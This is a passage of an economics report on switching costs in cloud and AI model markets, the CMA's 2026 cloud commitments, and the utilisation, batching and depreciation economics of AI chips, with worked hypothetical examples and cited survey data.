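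Switching costs explain only part of the high returns that the CMA measured. It attributed them mainly to market concentration and the cost of entry, and said that barriers to switching made the harm worse. Prices in recent years rose for some services and fell for others, so it did not find that providers were raising prices across the board on locked-in customers. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, but it did not measure an actual overcharge.

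Market shares can change even when hardly anyone switches. UK customers' cloud spending grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020, so more than 60% of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024 was added after 2020. Microsoft's share of basic infrastructure grew over those years while AWS's fell, and the main reason must have been where customers placed new work.

### The 2026 commitments

In July 2025, the CMA's inquiry recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for both AWS and Microsoft. On 31 March 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary changes, set out in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

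| Barrier | What AWS and Microsoft agreed for UK customers |
|---|---|
| Fees for leaving | Free data transfer for 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, even for customers moving only one service |
| Fees for using several clouds | Data transfer at no more than cost |
| Connections | Direct links between their data centres and to Google's |
| Interfaces | A process for customers or rivals to ask for information and features that help services work together |
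| Committed-spend discounts | No change |
| Microsoft's licences | No change |

The CMA saw no material progress on licensing, so it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would bring that software under the UK's toughest digital rules, and a final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the approach to the commitments sensible, but Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Hansford's objection is weaker for egress fees, because AWS and Microsoft agreed to write the new terms into customers' contracts, than for interfaces, where they mostly promised to follow a process rather than deliver a result.

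Free data transfers alone probably won't change much, because the cost of rewriting software remains. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* shows that Microsoft was already offering free transfers to customers leaving Azure by March 2024.

By the CMA's first check in October, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped the fees for customers who move and linked their data centres to rivals', according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage user logins across clouds and move systems more easily. AWS welcomed the update. Microsoft welcomed the CMA's view that its cloud position did not justify tougher rules, but disputed the proposal on business software and said all its products were open. In November, the CMA began asking developers how they use login controls and Kubernetes, software that runs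 applications in much the same way on different clouds, according to *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026). The CMA's next review is due in spring 2027.

In December 2026, the European Commission ordered AWS and Microsoft to bring their cloud services into line with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms, saying that proprietary technical features lock customers in (Woollacott (2026), in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*).

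AI may also make it easier to leave a cloud provider. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. Hyperscalers that sell these agents could therefore weaken one of the barriers that protect their cloud business.

### What it takes to change models

A basic request to a model is stateless, meaning that it contains everything the model needs and doesn't depend on anything the developer has stored. To try another developer's model for its claims summaries, the software company changes the web address, the account key and the model's name, and perhaps a few lines of code. If it uses an aggregator, it usually changes only the model's name.

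Switching providers is less simple during a long conversation, because the discount on stored prompt text applies only at the provider that stored it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested how much a customer loses by switching. It sent the same conversation to a DeepSeek model that had already stored it and to a Qwen model that had not, with twenty rounds each at 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

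For a 100,000-token conversation, the new provider's first charge was about 25 times what the old provider charged to reuse its stored copy. Almost all of the difference came from losing the old provider's discount of about 98% on stored text. The new provider charged 44% less than the old one would have charged to read the conversation from scratch. The customer pays the higher charge once, and only for conversations already under way. The test compared two cheap models and measured only price, so it doesn't show whether the new provider's answers were as good.

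Checking the answers is usually the expensive part. A software company writes its instructions for one model, learns which mistakes that model makes, and builds tests around them. In this invented example, the company considers moving its claims summaries to another model:

- Rerunning 2,000 old files at 25 cents each costs $500.
- Staff spend 100 hours, at $60 an hour, reading the summaries that changed, which costs $6,000.
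- An engineer's time to rewrite the instructions costs $8,000.
- A security review of the new supplier costs $5,500.

Suppose a company that sells summaries to insurers would have to spend $20,000 to switch models. If it serves one insurer, whose summaries cost $5,000 a year in tokens, a 20% discount saves $1,000 a year, which is too little to justify the move. If it serves a hundred such insurers, its token bill is $500,000 a year, and the same discount pays for the move in under three months. The work of testing a new model depends much more on how many tasks a company has than on how many tokens it buys. High-volume buyers can therefore justify switching more easily, and developers lose the most revenue when they leave.

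Security can be a reason to switch as well as an obstacle to switching. In a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), companies adopting a new model cited security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%).

Agents tie customers to a developer more strongly than single requests do. An agent is a model that works through several steps using tools, for example looking up a policy in the insurer's database before drafting a letter. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), developers describe tools to their models in different formats, so moving an agent to another developer's model takes extra programming. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, removes some of that work, but login methods and other details still differ. Developers also offer to store an agent's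 memory or a searchable index of the customer's documents, which are harder to move. The paper argues that such ties could grow even as token prices fall.

Consumers also face switching costs, though simpler ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) counts among them a user's chat history and the personal details a chatbot has learned from it, because neither moves easily to another service.

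| Source of switching cost | Cloud infrastructure | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Large, and costly to move until recently | None for single requests; memory and document indexes for agents |
| Interfaces | Hundreds of services, many specific to one provider | Similar for requests, less so for tools |
| Skills and testing | Staff trained on one cloud | Instructions and tests tuned to one model |
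| Approval | Security checks on a new provider | The same, unless the company's existing cloud already sells the model |
| Software licences | Microsoft's terms favour Azure | No close match, though sellers can bundle AI tools with office software |

Customers face fewer switching costs with AI models than with cloud computing, and most of those costs are lower, but the number is growing. Model developers have a clear incentive to add memory and other services that store customers' data, since they can't keep customers by serving requests alone.

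### One main model at a time

Usage data shows that companies concentrate on one model and that the leading model changes quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of companies buying models through Microsoft's Azure used a single model in a given month in mid-2023, and slightly more than half still did by mid-2025. Among those using at least two models in June 2025, most put over 90% of their usage on one, though a substantial minority used a second for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were experimenting with other models rather than relying on them.

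These figures measure loyalty to a developer imperfectly. Azure customers in that period mostly used OpenAI's models, so a company with two models might have got both from OpenAI. A company that also bought Anthropic's Claude elsewhere would have appeared to use only one developer.

The same study found rapid turnover on OpenRouter. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all tokens that month, about 30% in September, and none in February, when none of them was out yet. The leading developers changed too. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens in early 2025, Google passed 40% by mid-year, and xAI began taking share from both in late August with a cheap coding model.

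*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, found that many customers stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though they could easily switch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for prompt text ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (73% against 60%). When Anthropic released Claude 3.7, use of Claude 3.5 fell sharply, but use of other developers' models hardly changed. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks don't measure, or that its brand and fit with coding tools mattered.

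Fradkin also found that popular coding and chat apps used a mix of models. This is weaker evidence of multi-homing than it appears, because thousands of people use each app and each person could be using only one model. The finding is therefore compatible with the Azure figures.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open-weight models on OpenRouter could win substantial use within weeks, which they take as a sign of "low switching friction". But some early groups of users stayed much longer than later ones, apparently because the model was the first to do what they needed. If so, a developer that is first to solve a problem can keep those customers for a while after rivals catch up.

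### Paying six times as much

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied how much buyers pay to stay with closed models. On OpenRouter, closed models averaged 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open-weight models. Closed models scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks, and open-weight models usually caught up within three to six months.

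Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which a buyer used a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculated that moving all of that demand to the open-weight models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated a saving of about $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

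That figure is more a measure of the puzzle than a forecast of buyers' savings, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and benchmarks miss some of what buyers pay for. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, trust in a brand, poor information and distrust of foreign models as possible explanations, but say they can't separate them.

In the claims example, the company with one insurer would save about $4,200 a year by moving to a model at a sixth of the price. That is far less than the $20,000 cost of the move, so staying makes sense. The company with a hundred insurers would save about $417,000 a year. If it stays, switching costs are a poor explanation, and it probably believes that the closed model does the work better or carries less risk. Technical barriers are an especially weak explanation on OpenRouter, where changing models is about as easy as it can be.

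A developer whose customers stay because its model is better has to maintain that lead to keep them. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. The move suggests that a large enough price difference can outweigh both better quality and the cost of switching.

### Which companies changed supplier

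Evidence from 2026 covers more large companies than the OpenRouter data does. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The 11% switching rate is at least eleven times the rate the CMA found for cloud customers. If both rates held for five years, about 44% of AI teams would change provider at least once, compared with fewer than 5% of cloud customers. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from a survey of teams and the other covers all kinds of cloud customers.

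Spending shifted between providers much faster than the 11% suggests. Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. These numbers appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. In a survey of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, OpenAI still took about 56% of spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each investor's figures favour the company it owns part of, so the levels are unreliable, but both show Anthropic gaining share and OpenAI losing it.

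Most of the change came from companies adding suppliers. Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 companies and found that the share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from a peak of 62% to 56% (SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?*). OpenAI's net decline was less than a quarter of Claude's gain. In June 2026, most large companies that manage staff logins through Okta used more than one AI platform, and the share using only one fell by 1.2 percentage points in a month.

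These surveys and the Azure finding that most companies use one model can both be right, because they count different things. A company may pay for ChatGPT for its office staff and Claude for its programmers and still send nearly all the requests from its own software to one model.

a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, Andreessen Horowitz's own account of its survey, argues that switching costs are rising, partly because many companies still use older OpenAI models that "work well enough". That is weak evidence on its own. A company may leave a working system alone simply because it has no reason to touch it, and it may still choose another developer for its next project.

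The choices of new buyers have shifted even more than those of existing ones. *The Great AI Switching*, an individual's analysis of corporate card payments handled by Ramp, covers March 2024 to February 2026. Among companies buying AI for the first time, the share choosing OpenAI fell from 82% to 32%, while the share choosing Anthropic rose from 13% to 65%.

### How loyal customers produce new leaders

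A hypothetical market shows how the leader can change even when most customers stay with their developer. At the start of the year, 100 companies each send nearly all their requests to one developer. Over the year, 11 of them switch from developer A to developer B, and 100 other companies buy AI for the first time, 65 of them from B.

| | Companies mainly using A | Companies mainly using B |
|---|---|---|
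| January | 60 | 40 |
| Change supplier | −11 | +11 |
| First-time buyers | +35 | +65 |
| The following January | 84 | 116 |

B overtakes A even though 89% of the original customers did not switch. At any moment, every company relies mainly on one developer. The cloud market works similarly, but more slowly, because fewer customers leave and there are fewer new buyers relative to existing ones.

The leading model changes more often than the leading developer because most customers who switch models upgrade to a newer one from the same developer, as Claude's users did.

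The price example also explains why loyalty can end suddenly. A switching cost sets how much better a rival has to be before the customer moves. For a company with a $20,000 switching cost and a $500,000 token bill, a rival whose model is worth 5% more to it over a year is enough. A major model release can easily offer that much. Cloud providers seldom improved that much at once, and their customers needed a larger improvement to justify switching, so customers stayed loyal longer.

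For developers, this makes the "harvest" in Farrell and Shapiro's pattern hard to reach. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and a developer that raises prices after losing its lead gives customers a reason to leave. Upgrades within one model family are a more promising source of profit because customers seem to try their current supplier's next model first, though this helps the supplier only if that model is competitive.

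### Tied to the model or to the cloud

A company can be tied to a model without being tied to the cloud that runs it, or the reverse. All three hyperscalers resell Claude, so a customer whose software works only with Claude can still change clouds. A customer with all its records in AWS may find it hard to leave but easy to replace Claude with another model on Bedrock.

| Customer | Easier to change | Harder to change | Who gains from the tie |
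|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its data in AWS and buys models through Bedrock | Model | Cloud | AWS |
| Has instructions and tests tuned to Claude | Cloud | Model | Anthropic |
| Depends on Gemini, which only Google runs | Neither | Both | Google |
| Uses an open-weight model through an aggregator | Both | Neither | The customer |

Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually cost almost exactly the same wherever a customer buys them, so price gives customers little reason to leave the cloud they already use. Convenience and existing security approval are reasons to stay. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that data held in one place and tools built for one model can make a company dependent on one supplier even when many are available. It adds that routing software, which sends requests to different models through one interface, weakens that dependence.

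Open-weight models most clearly separate a customer's tie to a model from the tie to its host, because the customer can keep the model and change the host. Even so, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that some models with many hosts had little traffic, and suggests that demand also depends on the cost of moving and on how much testing customers have already done.

When the CMA reported in July 2025, there was little evidence that AI ties customers more closely to a cloud provider. The CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider and did little to increase demand for other cloud services, though it expected both effects to grow. Microsoft has another way to tie in customers, because it can build its Copilot assistant into office software that companies already use. According to Stanciuc, the CMA plans to check whether Microsoft's customers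 can freely choose other AI tools.

Hyperscalers that resell tokens are better placed than model developers to benefit from the kind of lock-in that AWS enjoyed, because their customers can switch models without moving their data. Bedrock's revenue could hold up even if Claude lost its lead, as long as Bedrock also offered the model that replaced it.

Customers can leave a company that only rents out AI chips more easily than a cloud provider with a full range of services. The CMA found that a small number of customers, mainly model developers, used these chips in the cloud. These customers have skilled engineers and often buy from several clouds already. They still have to move their data and adapt their software, especially if they switch to a different type of chip, but they don't depend on dozens of a provider's services, such as databases. A long contract is more likely to keep them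 than the cost of moving.

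## Utilisation of machines

Customers who can leave easily pose the greatest risk to a company whose machines cost nearly the same whether or not anyone uses them. Millbrook, the invented firm, earned a 9% return on invested capital when it sold 60% of its machine hours. With the same prices and costs, it would earn 17.5% if it sold 77% of them and 4.5% if it sold 51%. How much of its machines' time a provider can sell depends on how many customers share them and whether those customers are busy at the same time.

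### Why shared servers are fuller

Suppose a firm needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 100. To cover nearly every peak, it buys enough for the average plus three standard deviations, or 400 servers. On average, it uses a quarter of them.

A cloud provider serving many such firms needs much less spare capacity, because one firm's busy hour often falls in another's quiet one. If the firms' demands are independent, serving N of them multiplies the average by N but the standard deviation only by the square root of N:

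utilisation = 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × spread ÷ √N)

The spread is the standard deviation of one firm's demand divided by its average demand, which is 1 in this example. With 100 firms, the provider needs 10,000 servers on average and 13,000 to cover the peaks, so its utilisation is 77%. With 10,000 firms, its utilisation is 97%.

In 2010, Microsoft's *The Economics of the Cloud* listed this smoothing as one of three savings from large data centres, along with cheaper servers and applications that many customers share. The potential savings were large. Estimates from around that time put the average server at only 5% to 10% of its capacity, below the 20% that Bezos later gave as a ceiling for companies' own data centres.

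The calculation breaks down if customers tend to be busy together. Correlation measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated demands to 1 for demands that rise and fall in step. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of customers, and the same spread of 1, the formula becomes:

utilisation = 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N))

As N grows, the part under the square root shrinks towards ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, utilisation therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × √0.1), or about 51%.

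| Customers | Utilisation, independent demand | Utilisation, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% |
| 100 | 77% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 51% |

If the demands of each pair of customers have a correlation of 0.1, pooling any number of customers smooths total demand no more than pooling ten independent ones would. If demands are perfectly correlated, pooling smooths nothing, because the average and the spread of total demand grow in proportion. Joe Weinman's book *Cloudonomics* covers this case under the heading *Issues with Perfectly Correlated Demand*.

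Ordinary cloud customers seem to have been close to the favourable case. *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, co-written by the Microsoft economist McAfee, found that large hourly, daily or weekly swings in usage were very rare for individual customers and absent for whole data centres. Few customers' swings closely followed the market's. The study used these findings to explain why cloud providers could charge fixed prices rather than raising them at busy times.

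### Selling the same machine twice

Processors can be mostly idle even when rentals are steady. A customer may keep a machine running all month but use only a small part of its capacity, which gives the provider a chance to sell the rest again.

Suppose each customer buys four processor cores and uses one on average, with a standard deviation of one. A hundred customers pay for 400 cores, but 130 physical cores cover their combined use almost all the time. Selling more cores than physically exist is called oversubscription. Brooker (2023), an AWS engineer, calls it "a statistical bet" when describing the AWS service that runs customers' small programs on demand. AWS sets a target, such as giving every program all the resources it needs 99.99% of the time. Brooker treats average use as revenue and use at the 99.99th percentile as cost. The bet is safe only while customers' demands don't spike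 together.

Providers also rent out spare machines cheaply on condition that they can take them back at short notice. These interruptible machines suit work that can stop and restart, such as converting video. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* puts the rates for interruptible and reserved machines at 30% to 70% of the standard price. Since the spare machines would otherwise earn nothing, nearly all of the rent adds to profit.

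A provider that rents by the hour is also protected because its customers pay for the machine time they waste until they learn to use it better. Brand, Demirer and Finucane found large and lasting differences in how productively firms use the cloud computing they rent. New customers improved by 33% in their first year, and bringing every firm up to the 80th percentile would cut total electricity use by 17%.

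Companies that rent out AI chips by the hour have the same protection, but companies that sell tokens don't, because a customer who sends no requests pays nothing.

### Filling a batch

The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model can process a prompt. When the model generates the answer, the limit is how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. Requests in a batch share each read of the parameters, so batching helps much more with generating answers than with processing prompts.

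McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, fit a formula to response times for a model with 70 billion parameters. In simplified form it is:

time for a reply = time to read the prompt + output tokens × (fixed time + extra time for each request in the batch)

The fixed time is mostly spent reading parameters. The extra time is how much each added request delays every token of every reply in the batch, and it grows with the length of the prompts.

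Given what a chip can produce at full load, its cost per token follows from how much of that output the seller actually sells:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

The chip in the first section's example rents for $2 an hour and can generate 18 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost 14 cents at 77% utilisation and 44 cents at 25%. A seller charging 30 cents per million would keep about half its revenue at 77% utilisation, break even at 37%, and lose 14 cents per million at 25%.

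*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* measured this effect by sending more and more requests to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on one H100 chip that cost $6.98 an hour. Each request had a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer.

| Requests per second | Share of maximum output | Typical wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 seconds | $7.60 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05 seconds | $0.79 |
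| 25 | 85% | 0.11 seconds | $0.37 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.42 seconds | $0.32 |
| 100 | 100% | 2.6 seconds | $0.31 |

Cost falls steeply as the chip's load rises to about 25 requests a second. Beyond 50, extra requests mostly lengthen the queue. The standard monitoring tool can show the chip as busy even at one request a second, because it counts the time when any program is running. An operator who relies on that reading could believe a chip is full when it is producing 4% of what it could.

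A seller that promises fast replies can't run its machines at the load where cost is lowest. In one test, if the seller promised that 99% of requests would get their first token within 0.3 seconds and that later tokens would take at most 0.05 seconds each, Llama 3.1 could handle only 25 requests a second, at a cost 18% above the minimum. The same promise raised the cost by 91% for Mixtral, a larger model running on two chips. The test used random text and turned off the reuse of stored prompts, so a real service would usually do somewhat better at the same load.

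### The price of a faster reply

The trade-off is harsher for today's large models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能*, a benchmark page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the cost of running a leading open-weight model on Nvidia's B200. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* covers an older model at July 2026 chip prices, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 chips of the same generation as the B200.

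| Model and chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 | 50 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 | 94 | $2.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 | 138 | $5.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 on GB200 | 85 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 on GB200 | 152 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 on GB200 | 219 | $1.78 |

In both cases, speeding up replies by a factor of less than three multiplies the cost by nearly 30. These figures assume that the seller has enough requests to run the chip as efficiently as each speed allows, so the cost is even higher when there are fewer requests. A seller whose customers are willing to wait therefore has a large cost advantage over one whose customers all want immediate answers.

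### Discounts for patient customers

Developers offer batch discounts to customers who can wait, typically charging about half the normal price. The insurer could have the day's accident files summarized overnight and cut its yearly bill from $5,000 to $2,500. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) compares tokens with electricity because nobody can store either. Batch work partly substitutes for storage by moving demand to hours when chips would otherwise be idle.

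If a seller's ordinary customers use 51% of its capacity and it fills another 39% with half-price batch work, its revenue rises by 38% on the same chips. If a third of the ordinary customers then move to the batch rate, the gain falls to about 22%. Cloud providers face the same risk with interruptible machines, and AI providers limit it in the same way, by making the cheaper service too slow or unreliable for urgent work.

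Sellers also save work by reusing stored prompts, for which they charge roughly a tenth of the usual input price. Reuse saves more as prompts get longer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Customers sent about 14 prompt tokens for every token they received, and the typical answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred.

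Nixon and colleagues found that 99% of reuse of stored prompts came within 15 minutes of the previous request, so a seller does not have to keep the text for long. But customers rarely reuse each other's text, so adding customers doesn't raise the share of reused prompts, whereas adding customers to an ordinary cloud smooths demand for everyone.

Reuse also makes it harder to spread work evenly. A customer's stored text is held in the memory of one group of chips, and sending the next request there may overload that group while others are idle. At busy times, the platform's router spread a heavy customer's requests over many groups, which then held copies of the same text. The copies took up memory that other customers' prompts could have used.

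### Charging for priority

Customers in a hurry can pay for priority. AWS sells a priority tier on Bedrock, Google and Microsoft sell guaranteed capacity, and Anthropic has offered a faster mode for its Opus 4.6 model. McDougall and Sankaralingam modelled what such tiers are worth. In their model, a seller offers an economy tier on eight H100 chips at $18.32 an hour and a premium tier on eight B200 chips at $30.32. Customers differ in how much they will pay and how much they mind waiting, and the right pair of prices leads the impatient ones to choose the premium tier.

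The table gives the model's profit from two tiers compared with the better single tier, in the case that the study examines most closely.

| Longest wait that customers accept | Change in profit from offering two tiers |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −20% |
| 30 seconds | +26% |
| 50 seconds | +37% |
| 80 seconds | +52% |
| 100 seconds | +66% |

With a ten-second limit, the seller does better with H100 chips alone. Two tiers also lost money at most deadlines when customers valued each request ten times as highly, because it was then worth using the faster chips for everyone. Tiers pay best when the chips cost a large part of what a reply is worth.

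The model has one seller and leaves out queues and capacity limits. It is a reasonable argument for charging more for speed, but it can't show how much tiers raise utilisation, because the seller's chips in the model never sit idle waiting for customers. Sankaralingam also works for Nvidia, which makes both chips.

### Do AI customers peak together?

Office workers use AI in office hours, and programmers' agents run mostly while programmers are working. If most customers live in the same few time zones, their demand is correlated and pooling loses much of its value.

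*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service for AI models. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, most of all for a code-completion model. Similarly, Nixon and colleagues found that traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings, Universal Time.

One counterexample is *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026), which found no pronounced daily cycle in 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace with customers around the world. A seller with customers on every continent can apparently recover much of the benefit of pooling. Requests are easy to send abroad, since a 20,000-token accident file takes up less space than a photograph. However, an insurer may have to keep its files in its own country.

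Demand still comes in short bursts when customers are spread around the world. For the least bursty group of models in that marketplace, the busiest 5% of seconds contained about 9.5% of an hour's requests. For the smallest models, the share was 15% to 18% at times. A provider can absorb such bursts by queueing requests for a second or two if customers can wait, but it needs spare chips if they can't.

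Large customers weaken pooling even when everyone's demand is independent. Xiang and colleagues traced most of the bursts at Alibaba to a few top clients, while most clients were stable and predictable. If one of 100 independent customers accounts for 30% of the work and the other 99 share the rest equally, utilisation falls from 77% to 52% with the same spread as before. A correlation of 0.1 would lower it by about as much. A developer that sells much of its output to a few coding companies may face this problem even with thousands of customers.

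### Memory that is hard to share

Oversubscription also works less well on AI chips. A server can switch its processor between customers many times a second, so a brief shortage slows everyone a little. An AI chip has to keep the model in its memory while it waits for requests. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100, and each conversation in progress uses some of the remaining 10. The seller can't use that memory for another model without taking time to unload the first.

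Hosts with many little-used models have the most trouble keeping their machines busy. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied served 9,174 models, many with long gaps between requests. A model's busy and quiet periods tended to last, so a host could put models that are busy at different times on the same chips. A developer that sends most of its traffic to a few popular models has less need to do this, because requests from all its customers can share the same batches.

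### One day at DeepSeek

Sellers rarely publish how much of their chip capacity is in use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for one day, from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on 28 February, for the service that ran its V3 and R1 models. The service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, and 278 at the peak, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072.

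The Decoder reported that the models read 608 billion prompt tokens, 56.3% of them from storage, and wrote 168 billion. Dividing the day's cost by the tokens written gives about 52 cents per million, including the cost of reading the prompts.

DeepSeek kept average use at 82% of the peak by changing the number of machines that served customers. According to its own account, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* (2025), it used every machine for customers' requests at busy times of day and moved some to research and training at night. As with interruptible machines in the cloud, the spare capacity went to users who could wait, in this case the developer's own researchers. This saves money only if the researchers would otherwise have needed extra chips.

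The 82% is a high estimate of utilisation because it counts machines assigned to customers, even if the machines' batches were not full. Peak demand may also have been higher than recorded, because DeepSeek was using every machine it had at the peak and may not have been able to serve every request.

DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027 in one day if it had charged R1's prices for every token, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. That is 545% more than the chips cost for the day, or a margin of about 85% of revenue. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower, partly because it charged for only some of its services. The margin also excludes the costs of training and staff.

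DeepSeek needed only about 16% of its theoretical revenue to cover the cost of its chips. Paying for all 278 machines around the clock would have raised that cost to about $107,000, or 19% of the revenue. Idle machines would have affected its profit that day far less than the share of tokens it charged for.

The 2026 benchmark of R1 puts the cost at 6 cents per million output tokens, about a ninth of DeepSeek's 52 cents. The GB200 system and better software explain part of the gap. The benchmark also uses a constant full load and prompts about as long as the answers, while DeepSeek served real customers, who sent 3.6 prompt tokens per output token. A seller that budgets from the benchmark will underestimate its costs unless its traffic is as regular as the benchmark's.

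### Full machines and profitable machines

A fully used chip can still lose money. If the $2 chip's 18 million tokens an hour all sell at 8 cents per million, they bring in $1.44, which is 56 cents less than the chip costs. Selling fewer tokens at that price would lose more, but price cuts that fill batches can leave a seller with a loss.

Chips can also be fully used because there are too few of them. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and rising chip rents later in the year suggest that the shortage continued. During a shortage, sellers don't have to keep spare machines for peaks in demand, because customers wait, accept limits on their use or go without.

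Suppose a seller has a very large number of customers whose demands have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and their total demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of about 32. If total demand follows a bell curve and the seller turns away what it can't serve, its utilisation depends heavily on how much capacity it has built.

| Capacity | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| 60 units | 97% |
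| 100 units | 87% |
| 195 units, enough for nearly every peak | 51% |

Customer demand is the same in all three rows. A seller with 60 units might take its 97% utilisation as proof that pooling works and borrow to build more. Once it has enough units to meet peak demand, each unit earns about half as much, even if prices don't fall. Batch work and research would use some of the idle capacity, but batch work sells at lower prices and research brings in no outside revenue.

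High utilisation in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what AI data centres will earn when supply catches up with demand. The number of chips on rent is even weaker evidence, because the H100 that produced 4% of its maximum output would count as fully rented. The company renting it out would earn the full $6.98 an hour for as long as its customer could afford to pay $7.60 for a million tokens from a small model.

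## How long chips and models keep earning

A chip has to rent at a good price for enough years to repay its cost. Each company estimates the useful life of its own equipment, and the revenue an investment needs depends heavily on these estimates. Amazon, for example, estimates 30 years or more for data centres and five to six for chips and servers. Model developers also need to know how long their models will earn enough to repay their cost, but the history of the cloud is much less useful for estimating that.

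### How cloud firms lengthened server lives

In 2019, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spread the cost of a server over about three years. By 2024, all three were spreading it over six years for most of their servers.

| Company | Assumed life of servers | What it did in 2025, as AI spending grew |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four years from 2020, five from 2022, six from 2024 | Cut some servers and network gear to five years |
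| Microsoft | Four years from mid-2020, six from mid-2022 | Kept a range of two to six years for computer equipment |
| Google | Four years from 2021, six from 2023 | Kept six years |
| Meta | Five years from late 2022 | Lengthened to five and a half years |

The firms had reasons for the longer lives. Ordinary processors were improving more slowly, and cloud software moves work off a machine that fails, so a provider can run old servers until they break. Many customers don't care how old the processor is. Longer lives also raise reported profit, because spreading $60 billion of servers over six years instead of five cuts the annual expense from $12 billion to $10 billion. Amazon's move from five years to six added about $3 billion to its operating profit in 2024.

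Amazon attributed its 2025 cut in server lives to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It had also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $0.9 billion in the last quarter of 2024. This is fairly good evidence that AI shortens the life of hardware, since Amazon gave up profit to make the change. But Meta, which buys many of the same chips for its own services, lengthened its server lives in the same month as Amazon's cut.

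The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made the most quoted case that AI chips have shorter useful lives than their buyers assume. In November 2025 he estimated that the largest buyers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argued that Nvidia's products follow a cycle of two to three years and that buyers should not assume longer lives.

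Assuming a longer life for chips moves their cost to later years but doesn't reduce it. A company that buys $60 billion of chips every year eventually records $60 billion a year in depreciation, whatever life it assumes. While purchases are growing, a longer assumed life makes profits look better than they will once growth stops. The assumed life has no effect on cash, which depends on how long customers keep paying to rent the chips.

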